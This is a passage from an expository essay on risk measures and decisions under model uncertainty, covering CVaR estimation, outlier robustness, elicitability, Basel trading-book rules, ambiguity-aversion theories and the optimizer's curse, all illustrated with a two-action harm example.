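| Spectral (worse of two draws) | 0.029 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
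| Entropic, $\theta = 20$ | 0.035 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Worst case | 0.110 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### How many samples a tail average needs

The axioms are stated for a known distribution. In practice, the risk measure must be estimated from data, and most of the data contribute little to an estimate of the tail. With 1,000 observations, the estimate of CVaR is the average of the worst 50 at the 95% level and of the worst 10 at the 99% level.

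The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives an estimate of the error in the CVaR. The expression is almost flat near the best $c$, so a small error in $c$ has little effect. The remaining error comes from estimating the average of $\max(L - \mathrm{VaR}, 0)$, which the formula divides by $e$. For large samples, the standard error of the CVaR is therefore the standard deviation of $\max(L - \mathrm{VaR}, 0)$ divided by $e\sqrt{n}$. The table gives the results for a normal loss with standard deviation $\sigma$.

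| Quantity to estimate | Standard error, in units of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ | Samples needed, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1 |
| VaR at 95% | 2.11 | 4.5 |
| CVaR at 95% | 2.47 | 6.1 |
| CVaR at 97.5% | 3.20 | 10.2 |
| VaR at 99% | 3.73 | 13.9 |
| CVaR at 99% | 4.59 | 21 |

At the same confidence level, estimating CVaR takes more data than estimating VaR. But if losses are normally distributed, a 97.5% CVaR is easier to estimate than a 99% VaR. With 1,000 observations, the standard error is about 4% of the true value for the CVaR and 5% for the VaR.

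A heavier tail reverses this. If a loss is at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, the error with 1,000 observations is about 13% for the 97.5% CVaR and 10% for the 99% VaR. If the probability falls only as $1/x^2$, the variance is infinite and the formula for CVaR no longer works, though the one for VaR still does. CVaR is thus hardest to estimate for heavy-tailed losses, where looking beyond the VaR matters most.

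No risk measure can make up for scenarios missing from the sample. Suppose one tenth of all plausible models give 0.11 for action A and the rest give 0.01, and an engineer trains ten models that are effectively random draws from this population. The chance that all ten give 0.01 is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and in that case CVaR, entropic risk and the worst case all equal the mean, 0.01. The engineer needs 29 models for a 95% chance of including at least one that gives 0.11.

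### Sensitivity to outliers

Suppose the machine's owner has 1,000 yearly repair bills, of which 900 are 0, 80 are 100 and 20 are 1,000. A clerk then mistakenly adds a zero to one of the largest bills, making it 10,000. The 95% CVaR averages the worst 50 bills, so it rises by 9,000/50 = 180, from 460 to 640. The 95% VaR stays at 100. Entropic risk with $\theta = 0.01$ rises from about 609 to about 9,309, so the typing error almost completely determines its new value.

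Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) found a conflict between subadditivity and robustness, where a robust estimate is one that changes little when the data change a little. A weighted average of quantiles is robust only if it gives no weight to the most extreme ones, but subadditivity requires giving the largest losses at least as much weight as any others.

VaR isn't always more stable than CVaR. The 98% VaR of the repair bills is 100, but if the clerk enters a bill for 100 as 1,000, it jumps to 1,000. The 98% CVaR is 1,000 before and after the mistake. VaR is stable when many observations lie near the quantile, but unstable when the quantile is at the edge of a gap in the data.

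The value of robustness depends on what the outlier is. If it is a typing error, ignoring it improves the estimate. But VaR at 90% also ignores the one model whose prediction for action A differs from the rest. That model may have learned something wrong, or it may be the only one that correctly predicts a real danger. A robust measure treats its prediction as an error in either case. Checking the unusual cases by hand and then using CVaR would take more work, but it wouldn't assume that outliers are errors.

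### Can forecasts be scored?

Suppose two forecasters report the risk of the same loss every day, and we want to use the outcomes to judge who is better. If they forecast the mean, we can compare their average squared errors, because the true mean has the smallest expected squared error. A risk measure is elicitable if some penalty, computed from the forecast and the outcome, is smallest in expectation only when the forecast is the measure's true value.

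VaR is elicitable. For the 90% VaR, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the forecast lowers the expected penalty as long as the outcome exceeds the forecast more than 10% of the time, so the best forecast is the 90% quantile.

Gneiting (2011) showed that CVaR isn't elicitable, meaning that no penalty on forecasts is always lowest on average when the forecast is the true CVaR. For example, suppose loss P is always 10, while loss Q is 20 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise. Both have a 90% CVaR, the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, of 10. If a fair coin decides which loss applies, the combined loss is 20 with a probability of 2.5%, 10 with a probability of 50%, and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is 12.5. But a penalty that made 10 the best forecast for both P and Q would also make 10 the best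 forecast for the combined loss, because the expected penalty there is the average of the expected penalties for P and Q. So no penalty can make CVaR the best forecast for all three losses.

The same test rules out mean plus one standard deviation. A guaranteed loss of 10 and a fair coin toss between losses of 0 and 10 both have a risk of 10 under this measure, but an equal mixture of the two has a risk of 11.8. Entropic risk passes the test because it depends only on the mean of $e^{\theta L}$, and squared error can be used to score forecasts of that mean.

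Fissler and Ziegel (2016) largely solved the problem for CVaR by asking for two numbers. If each forecaster reports a VaR $v$ and a CVaR $c$ together, a penalty can score the pair. When $c$ is positive, one such penalty for an outcome $y$ is

$$\ln c + \frac{1}{c}\left(v + \frac{\max(y-v,\,0)}{e}\right).$$

By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the average of the bracketed term is smallest when $v$ is the true VaR, where it equals the true CVaR. Substituting this value leaves $\ln c + \mathrm{CVaR}/c$, which is smallest when $c$ equals the true CVaR.

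The lack of elicitability is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. The scarcity of tail outcomes is a more lasting difficulty. With a tail share of 2.5%, only about six days in a 250-day trading year provide direct evidence about the size of losses beyond the VaR, so it may take many years to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

### Why bank regulators changed measures

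In response to the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall (bank regulators' name for CVaR) because it captures tail risk better (*Fundamental review of the trading book*, 2012). In 2013 the committee wrote that banks hadn't held enough capital for their trading to absorb the losses, and that its first revisions, in July 2009, hadn't fully fixed the framework.

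The old trading-book rules for banks used VaR at 99%, and the new ones use expected shortfall at 97.5%. AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, a training guide, lists the lack of incentive to monitor tail risk among the weaknesses that prompted the change. Suppose a bank sells insurance that has a 0.9% chance of costing it 100. The 99% VaR is 0 and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 36. If the possible cost were 1,000, the VaR would still be 0, but the expected shortfall would be 360.

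The switch from VaR to expected shortfall did not raise every bank's capital requirement, because it also lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. For a normal loss, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. For the heavy-tailed loss whose chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$, the 97.5% expected shortfall is about 11% higher than the 99% VaR.

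The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks that use their own models to compute expected shortfall every day and calibrate it to a period of stress, the 12 months with the worst losses for the current portfolio in a history going back at least to 2007. The worst 2.5% of a year is about six trading days, so the capital requirement depends largely on a few days, mostly from one past crisis. The basic calculation covers losses over 10 days, and the bank may use overlapping periods, so one day of heavy losses can appear in several of the worst observations.

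The rules also limit how much diversification can lower a bank's capital requirement. A bank calculates expected shortfall for its whole portfolio, using its own estimates of correlations, and separately for each of five classes of risk, such as interest rates and shares. The requirement is the average of the bank-wide figure and the sum of the five separate ones. If the bank-wide figure is 60 and the others add up to 100, the requirement is 80. So although the committee chose a subadditive measure, it gives banks credit for only half of the diversification their models estimate between these classes.

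For risks with too little data to model, the Basel Committee requires banks to use a stress scenario at least as prudent as the expected shortfall calculation. If a bank can't produce a scenario its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss, which is a worst-case measure.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

The Basel text has been in effect since January 2023, but it binds banks only once their own jurisdictions adopt it. On 4 June 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* that an adjusted version would apply in the EU for three years from January 2027. This version includes a multiplier to offset increases in capital requirements for banks that the new rules would adversely affect. The European Parliament and the member states could still object to it, and in August the EU's banking authority, the EBA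 (2026), noted that they were still examining it.

Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* called this decision a three-year delay, while AFME (2026), which represents banks, described it as implementation with a multiplier that offsets the increases until 2029. Both descriptions fit, since the new calculations start in 2027 but most of their effect on capital comes later.

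The EU was waiting for other countries. American regulators published a new proposal on 19 March 2026. According to the European Commission, it departs from the Basel standards and doesn't make clear when it would first apply. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without a deadline, banks' risk teams would struggle to get resources for the work. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) plans to introduce the rules for internal models in January 2028, a year after the other rules.

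The treatment of diversification is still disputed. In December 2026, Wilkes reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that dealers wanted the EU's final rules to include a new correlation parameter that would recognise diversification across asset classes.

The change to expected shortfall may affect fewer banks than the committee's documents suggest. Banks can instead use a standardised approach, with formulas set by the regulator, which the PRA describes as simpler but typically requiring more capital. The PRA's *CP9/26* (2026) notes that a "surprisingly small number" of firms had planned to use internal models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that BMO and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, chose the standardised approach. Reforms based on the American proposal could make internal models more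 attractive, but *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in November that their use was likely to increase only slightly, with few trading desks using them.

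## Should doubt about a probability change a decision?

Several of the risk measures above rank action B ahead of action A because one of A's ten models gives a 0.11 probability of harm, even though A has the lower posterior mean, at 0.02 against 0.03. Decision theorists have argued for about a century over whether such disagreement between models should affect a decision. On the Bayesian view, a single choice with fixed stakes should depend only on the posterior mean. Critics have proposed rules that penalise disagreement, but those rules can lead people to pay to avoid information. Bayesians can also have reason to be wary of A, for example when a system will use it many times.

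### The case for the average

Suppose harm costs $h$ whichever action causes it. If model $i$ has posterior probability $p_i$ and gives harm a probability of $\theta_i$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\theta_i\,h = h\,\bar\theta,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the posterior mean. The spread of the $\theta_i$ doesn't appear in the result.

If the posterior is accurate, the dissenting model would be right in 100 of 1,000 unrelated decisions in which the models split as they do over A. Action A would then cause about 11 harms in those 100 decisions and 9 in the other 900, or 20 in total. Action B would cause 30 across the 1,000. A system that adds one standard deviation to each estimate would choose B every time and cause ten more harms.

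The average already includes the model that differs from the others. That model doubles A's estimate from 0.01 to 0.02, so adding a penalty for disagreement counts it a second time.

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't justify the extra penalty for doubt either. Under expected utility theory, a person can treat a loss of 1,000 as more than ten times as bad as a loss of 100. But a yes-or-no harm has only two outcomes, so the utility function can only set how much worse one is than the other. A has the higher expected utility however large that difference is.

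Expected utility is usually defended by deriving it from simpler principles, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did. Johnstone and Lindley list their axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity, independence and dominance. Several of these concern compound lotteries, in which a first draw decides which lottery to play. Doubt about the model looks like a compound lottery, since one draw picks the model and another decides whether harm occurs. If only the overall chance of each outcome matters, a person should treat action A exactly like an action with a known 0.02 probability of harm.

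Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived them from a person's preferences. Savage rejected the idea of using second-order probabilities to express how sure someone is of a probability. Anyone who has second-order probabilities can use them as weights to average the possible probabilities into a single one, and use that instead. If the person is also unsure of the second-order probabilities, they need a third order, and so on without end.

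De Finetti denied that unknown probabilities exist. He regarded a probability as a person's own price for a bet, and argued that someone whose prices don't follow the rules of probability can be made to lose for certain. Suppose someone prices bets at the mean plus half a standard deviation. A ticket that pays 1 if action A causes harm costs 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't costs 0.98 + 0.015 = 0.995. An opponent who sells this person both tickets collects 1.03 and pays out 1 whether or not A causes harm.

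The standard reply to de Finetti's argument is that nobody has to buy and sell at the same price. A cautious person could buy tickets only at a discount and sell them only at a premium, and the opponent could not then be certain of a gain. The argument therefore works only against people who have already agreed to name a single price.

A more practical problem is that the amount added for doubt depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities into models. A model that included every physical detail might give harm a probability of either 0 or 1. If 2% of such models predict harm, the mean is still 0.02, but the standard deviation across models is 0.14. Combining the ten models into one gives a standard deviation of zero. The mean is the same in every case, so a rule that uses only the mean doesn't require anyone to choose a level of detail.

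### Keynes and Ellsberg

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other contains them in an unknown proportion, with no reason to expect more of either color. The probability of drawing white is one half for both, but Keynes said that the argument for this figure has more *weight* when we know the proportion. More relevant evidence always adds weight, even if it leaves the probability unchanged. Keynes suspected that weight should affect decisions, but he found the question perplexing and gave no rule.

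In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg gave examples in which many people's choices are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. In one version, an urn contains 40 black balls and 80 others that are red and yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn, with the prizes counted as gains.

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
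| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Many people prefer betting on black to betting on red, but prefer betting on red or yellow to betting on black or yellow. If they were using probabilities, the first preference would mean that black is more likely than red, and the second that red is more likely than black, since yellow pays the same in both bets. Savage's sure-thing principle rules out this combination, because it requires that when two options have the same result in some event, the choice between them doesn't depend on what that result is.

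Many people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the many experiments that Ellsberg inspired. Most subjects prefer known odds when they stand to gain, but some studies find that most prefer unknown odds when they stand to lose. If those studies are right, people's preferences are a weak argument for penalising doubt about the probability of harm.

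Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, suggest that people may make Ellsberg's choices because they worry about choosing wrongly on vague information. The bet on black wins with probability 1/3, whereas the bet on red could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. Klibanoff and colleagues grant that it is debatable whether this worry is rational, but they have no doubt that many people would stand by their choices after reflection.

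### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982), describe a woman invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and thinks they are equally good. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better, but not which one. She gives each player a one-half probability of winning in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet more readily on the first.

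They propose that a person judge how reliable each probability distribution in a set is and discard those below a chosen level. The person then finds each option's lowest expected utility under the remaining distributions and picks the option for which this is highest. Action A scores 0.11 and loses to B if the dissenting model is reliable enough to keep, but scores 0.01 and wins if that model is discarded. The rule makes the person's judgement of reliability explicit, but a small change in that judgement can reverse the decision.

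Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule an axiomatic basis in 1989. In Gilboa and Schmeidler, *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, a person values an option $f$ at

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C}\,\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)],$$

where $u$ is utility and $C$ is a set of probability distributions. With losses, the minimum becomes a maximum, and we get the worst average loss over the set.

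This rule reproduces Ellsberg's choices. Suppose $C$ contains every distribution that gives black a probability of 1/3, and the prizes are measured in utility. The bet on black is worth 3.33, and the bet on red is worth 0 because there may be no red balls. The bet on red or yellow is worth 6.67, while the bet on black or yellow is worth only 3.33.

The main departure from expected utility is an axiom called uncertainty aversion. It requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either, and allows it to be better. For example, bets on red and on yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case. Holding half of each pays 5 if the ball is red or yellow, so the combination is worth 3.33 whatever the proportion of red to yellow. The bets hedge each other because the worst case for red is the best case for yellow. The other new axiom, as Gilboa and Schmeidler explain it, requires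 that mixing both options with the same certain outcome leaves their ranking unchanged, whereas expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option.

The axioms determine $C$ from the person's choices, so $C$ need not be a list of the models the person thinks possible. Klibanoff and colleagues see this as a problem because a larger set could mean either more doubt or a stronger dislike of the same doubt, and the theory doesn't separate the two. We could instead fix $C$ as the set of all credible models, but then the rule allows only extreme caution.

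### The smooth model

Klibanoff and colleagues keep the probabilities of the models and add a curved function:

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is a possible probability distribution and $\mu$ gives the probability that it is the right one. The rule calculates the option's expected utility under each $\pi$, applies the increasing function $\varphi$ to each value, and averages the results, weighted by $\mu$. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the rule gives the same choices as expected utility. If $\varphi$ is concave, meaning it flattens as utility rises, an unfavourable $\pi$ lowers the average by more than an equally favourable one raises it.

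In one special case, ambiguity aversion is constant and $\varphi(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}/\alpha$. If harm has a utility of −1 and no harm has 0, the rule then ranks actions by the entropic risk of the ten estimates, where a higher $\alpha$ means more caution. B is the better choice when $\alpha$ is above about 15. Unlike the worst-case rule, this rule gives an outlying model less influence when its posterior probability is lower, and it allows two people with the same beliefs to have different attitudes to doubt.

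Savage would have asked why anyone who has $\mu$ doesn't simply average. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone whose best guess is that an expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. The person has much less evidence for this guess than for a 20% chance of winning a lottery with known odds, and so wants to be more careful with it. A Bayesian would answer that the person should look for a better guess if this one is poor, and that until they find one, 20% already reflects what they know. The two sides disagree about whether the quality of the evidence for a probability can be a reason to act differently, separate from the probability itself.

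The original axioms also rely on preferences between bets on which distribution is right. Such bets are hard to interpret if nobody will ever find out which one is. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same formula from preferences between more ordinary options. They also study the case where the person believes enough data would reveal the true distribution.

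### A penalty on variance across models

The smooth model leads to a penalty on disagreement, separate from the one on chance. *Alpha as Ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino, 2013) derives the disagreement penalty by extending the Arrow–Pratt approximation. Under this approximation, for small risks, a risk-averse person treats an uncertain loss roughly like its mean plus $\lambda/2$ times its variance, where $\lambda$ measures aversion to chance.

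Suppose that under model $i$ the loss has mean $m_i$ and variance $s_i^2$. If the person knew that this model was right, the loss would be about as bad as a certain loss of

$$m_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}s_i^2.$$

The person doesn't know which model is right, so this amount is itself uncertain. Let $\lambda + \theta$ be the person's aversion to uncertainty about the model. Applying the approximation again, this time across models, gives

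$$\mathbb{E}[L] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] + \frac{\lambda+\theta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(m).$$

By the law of total variance, $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ and $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ add up to the total variance of the loss. We can therefore rewrite the expression as

$$\mathbb{E}[L] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(L) + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(m).$$

If $\theta$ is zero, the person dislikes doubt about the model exactly as much as chance, and disagreement matters only through the total variance. The extra term appears only if the person dislikes doubt more than chance.

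With $\lambda = 0$, the formula ranks B above A only if $\theta$ is above 22, while the threshold in the exact smooth model is about 15. Like other variance penalties, the formula can also violate monotonicity, and it ranks action C below B if $\theta$ is above 74.

Maccheroni and colleagues use the formula to study portfolios. An investor who divides money between a safe asset and one uncertain asset should put this share in the uncertain one:

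$$w = \frac{\text{expected excess return}}{\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r) + \theta\,\mathrm{Var}(m)}.$$

Suppose the expected excess return over the safe asset is 4%, the standard deviation of the return $r$ is 20% and $\lambda$ is 2. An investor with no special dislike of ambiguity puts half of the money in the uncertain asset. If the models' mean returns have a standard deviation of 5% and $\theta$ is 16, the share falls to a third. If investors find foreign markets harder to model, the same effect might explain why many of them keep too much of their money in their own country.

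### Changed plans and unwanted information

The most serious objections to these rules concern how they handle new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Their examples use Ellsberg's urn and the worst-case rule, but they say the problem affects nearly every theory that allows Ellsberg's choices.

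Suppose a woman who uses the worst-case rule will win 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she will learn this and then bet on black or red. She plans to choose red, because in advance she values a bet on red or yellow at 6.67 and a bet on black or yellow at only 3.33. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule. The probability of black now lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of red between 0 and 2/3. She therefore values the bet on black at 3.33 and the bet on red at 0, so she abandons her plan and chooses black.

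If she doesn't foresee this, she can lose money for certain. Suppose she could have the bet on "black or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee to choose between black and red later. She pays the fee because she intends to choose red. When the time comes she chooses black, and ends up with the bet she could have had for free, minus the fee.

If she does foresee it, she would rather not know whether the ball is yellow, because without that information she can commit to red or yellow. She would pay up to 3.33 to avoid finding out, which is strange because her original complaint was a lack of information.

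She could instead stick to her plan through willpower, but then money she has already spent affects her choices. Suppose the prize for yellow is optional and costs 3. She buys it, because 6.67 − 3 is more than the 3.33 she could get from black alone, and later bets on red. If it costs 4, she doesn't buy it and later bets on black. In both cases she knows only that the ball isn't yellow, and the two bets differ by the same amounts.

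Defenders of ambiguity aversion have proposed several remedies. One, from Siniscalchi, is to plan ahead with one's future choices in mind, which avoids the certain loss but does not remove the aversion to information. One might compare the woman who plans this way to a smoker who throws away her cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a craving is physical, whereas a person can change how she represents doubt after reflection.

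Hanany and Klibanoff let the woman discard any distributions that would make her abandon her plan. After paying 3 for the yellow prize, she drops those that give red a probability below 1/6. Red and black are then equally good, so she has no reason to switch. If she hadn't bought the prize, she would have kept those distributions, so her beliefs about the ball depend on what she bought.

Epstein and Schneider allow only sets of distributions that can't cause reversals. If we combine the probability of "not yellow" from one distribution in the set with the probability of black given "not yellow" from another, the result must also be in the set. The set for Ellsberg's urn doesn't meet this condition. One distribution gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and another gives black a probability of 1/3 once yellow is excluded. Combining them gives black a probability of 1/9, although we know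 that a third of the balls are black. If we add all such combinations to the set, black's probability can be anything from 1/9 to 1. A bet on red or yellow is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the woman prefers black or yellow from the start and doesn't change her mind. But this means she no longer makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

These examples don't show that penalising disagreement is wrong in a single choice when no more information will arrive. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that such choices are usually simplified versions of longer problems, and that a standard of rationality should hold in both. Their argument seems strong when applied to systems that act repeatedly and learn.

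They also think that Ellsberg's subjects are misapplying a sensible habit of preferring known odds. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet with unknown odds may have chosen the odds. A stranger who fills the urn after hearing which colour you picked can make sure you lose. Nobody manipulates the urn in a fair experiment, so the habit is a mistake there. On this view, caution about A is reasonable if someone who wants the harm to happen can influence which model is right.

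### One doubt, many decisions

Bayesians who reject all of these rules can still have reasons to avoid action A. One is that the same doubt may affect many decisions at once. Suppose a system uses A 100 times. If the dissenting model is wrong, we should expect one harm, and if it is right, 11. The average is 2, as it would be if the probability were known to be 0.02, but the total is much more uncertain. If the harms are independent once the right model is fixed, the variance of the total is

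$$100 \times 0.0187 + 100^2 \times 0.0009 = 10.87,$$

and the standard deviation is about 3.3. With a known probability of 0.02, the standard deviation would be 1.4. The epistemic part of the variance grows with the square of the number of uses, while the aleatoric part only grows in proportion. For a single use the epistemic part is under 5% of the variance, but from the 21st use onward it is the larger part.

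| | 100 uses of A | 100 uses with a known 0.02 | 100 uses of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harms | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Chance of at least ten harms | 6.7% | 0.003% | 0.09% |
| Average squared number of harms | 14.9 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

Whether this favours B depends on how the damage adds up. If each harm is equally bad however many others there are, A is still better, because 2 is less than 3. But ten harms may be more than ten times as bad as one, for example if they overwhelm a hospital or bankrupt an insurer. If the total damage grows with the square of the number of harms, B is better. With a known probability of 0.02, A would have been much better, so the disagreement changes the decision here even for someone with no special dislike of ambiguity.

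This argument applies to the decision to use A 100 times, and it doesn't justify adding the same penalty to each individual use. It also requires someone to say how fast the loss grows, which is a judgement about the harms themselves and may be easier to defend than a multiplier.

### When information may arrive

Doubt also matters if someone can resolve it. Suppose a test could show which model is right before the system chooses once between A and B. If the dissenting model is right, the system chooses B, with a 0.03 probability of harm. Otherwise it chooses A, with a probability of 0.01. The expected probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.012, compared with 0.02 without the test. The test is worth running, or waiting for, if doing so is less bad than adding 0.008 to the probability of harm. If A's probability of harm were known to be 0.02, the test would not improve the choice.

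The value of waiting depends on whether the information could change the choice, which the standard deviation alone doesn't show. If action B had a harm probability of 0.12, A would be better under every model and the test would be worthless, even though the models' estimates for A would differ as much as before.

A system that uses A repeatedly can learn from the results. If A causes harm the first time, the dissenting model's posterior probability rises from 10% to 0.1 × 0.11/0.02 = 55%, and A's posterior mean rises to 0.065. A system that used A until the first harm and then used B for the rest of the 100 uses would cause about 1.9 harms on average. If the dissenting model were right, it would cause about 3.7, instead of 11 from using A every time. This strategy works only if harms are visible soon after they occur and a single one is tolerable. If the first harm would be a disaster, or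 if all 100 uses happen at once, the system has to learn in some other way or choose B.

### The optimizer's curse

So far, 0.02 has been a posterior mean, but in practice it is often a raw estimate. The action that looks safest is then probably less safe than it looks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that even if each estimate is right on average, choosing the best-looking option tends to select one whose error makes it look better than it is.

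*Optimizer's curse* reproduces a simple example with three options that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. When the estimates are of harm, the lowest one tends to be too low. If 30 actions all have a harm probability of 0.05 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the safest-looking action will seem to have a harm probability of about 0.03.

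The curse is weaker when one option is clearly the best, because the errors then rarely affect the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern after correcting a mistake in the simulations for their original paper.

Their remedy is to treat the estimates as evidence and calculate posterior means. Suppose the true harm probabilities of similar actions are spread around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $x$ has an error with standard deviation $s$. If both distributions are roughly normal, the corrected estimate is

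$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(x-m).$$

The correction moves each estimate towards the mean, and moves less reliable estimates further. Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism". If the assumed distributions are right, the chosen option is no worse on average than its corrected estimate.

In the table below, $m$ is 0.03 and $\tau$ is 0.01.

| Action | Raw estimate | Standard deviation of error | Corrected estimate | Raw estimate plus one standard deviation |
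|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| G | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| H | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| J | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.070 |

F looks safest, but G is safer after the correction because its estimate is more accurate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also notes that the correction can change which option wins. Adding one standard deviation to each estimate leads to the same choice between F and G, so it can roughly substitute for the correction when a system compares options that look unusually good.

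The two methods disagree about options that look worse than average. J looks bad, but its estimate is unreliable, so the correction lowers the estimate to 0.034 and ranks J ahead of H, while the surcharge raises it to 0.070 and ranks J far behind. A fixed multiplier also doesn't adjust for the number of options, although the curse is more than twice as strong with 30 options as with three.

The correction needs values for $m$ and $\tau$. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates them from the options, so that the spread of the estimates shows how far to trust an extreme one. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who co-wrote a similar but little-noticed paper in 2007, says that both papers used this method. The method works best with many comparable options, so with only A and B, choosing $m$ and $\tau$ is mostly a matter of judgement.

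### What if none of the models is right?

The posterior divides all the probability among the ten models, leaving none for the possibility that they are all wrong. Models trained in the same way may share the same omission. A Bayesian can set aside some probability for a missing model. Suppose that model gets 5% of the probability and gives each action a 0.5 probability of harm. The estimated probability of harm then rises to 0.044 for A and about 0.054 for B. A is still better, so general doubt about the models gives no reason to switch.

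Disagreement can matter if it is a sign that the models are unreliable for the case at hand. Ten models may agree about B because they were trained on many similar cases, and may split over A because it is unfamiliar. If the missing model gets a weight of 5% for A but only 1% for B, the estimates are 0.044 and about 0.035, and B is better. This resembles a penalty on disagreement, but it rests on a factual claim that can be checked against past cases.

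Theorists on both sides have linked ambiguity to missing possibilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite results by Gilboa and Schmeidler and by Mukerji that apply to one type of ambiguity model. In these results, beliefs that break the rules of probability are ordinary probabilities on a fuller list of possibilities than the model includes. Bayesians will take this as a reason to write a fuller list. Their opponents can say that people need a way to act when they don't know what to add.

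Bayesian theory offers little help with the 5%. *Rejoinder* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) credits the pioneers of ambiguity theory with exposing a weakness in the Bayesian method, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how to form one. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories for people whose beliefs no Bayesian prior can express. Someone who can't defend an exact figure can still find the value at which the decision would change. If the missing model gets 1% for B, action A is better as long as the figure for A is below about 3%. An engineer could then count how often all the models were badly wrong in past cases where they split this way.

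## How is a risk measure applied to a distribution over models?

Someone who wants to be cautious about the disagreement over action A can apply a risk measure either to the harm itself or to the probability of harm, which varies from model to model. With the standard deviation, the two choices gave opposite rankings of A and B. The same problem arises for every other risk measure.

### The harm or its probability

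If a harm counts as a loss of 1, its posterior mean probability $p$ determines the whole distribution of the loss, and therefore the value of any law-invariant measure. With a tail share $e$, the CVaR of the harm is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(\frac{p}{e},\,1\right).$$

If the probability of harm $p$ is smaller than the tail share $e$, the tail contains all the harmful cases and some harmless ones, and its average is $p/e$. Otherwise every case in the tail is harmful, and the average is 1. At 95% confidence, the CVaR is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 for A and 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 for B. A's CVaR would still be 0.4 if all ten models gave it a harm probability of exactly 0.02.

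A more cautious measure doesn't reverse this ranking. Suppose one hypothetical action causes harm if a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is below 0.02, and another causes harm if the same number is below 0.03. Their harms have the same distributions as those of A and B, so a law-invariant measure gives them the same values as A and B. The second action causes harm whenever the first does, so a monotone measure can't rate the first as riskier. A measure with both properties therefore ranks A at least as well as B, though the two can tie, as they do under the CVaR at 98%, which is 1 for both.

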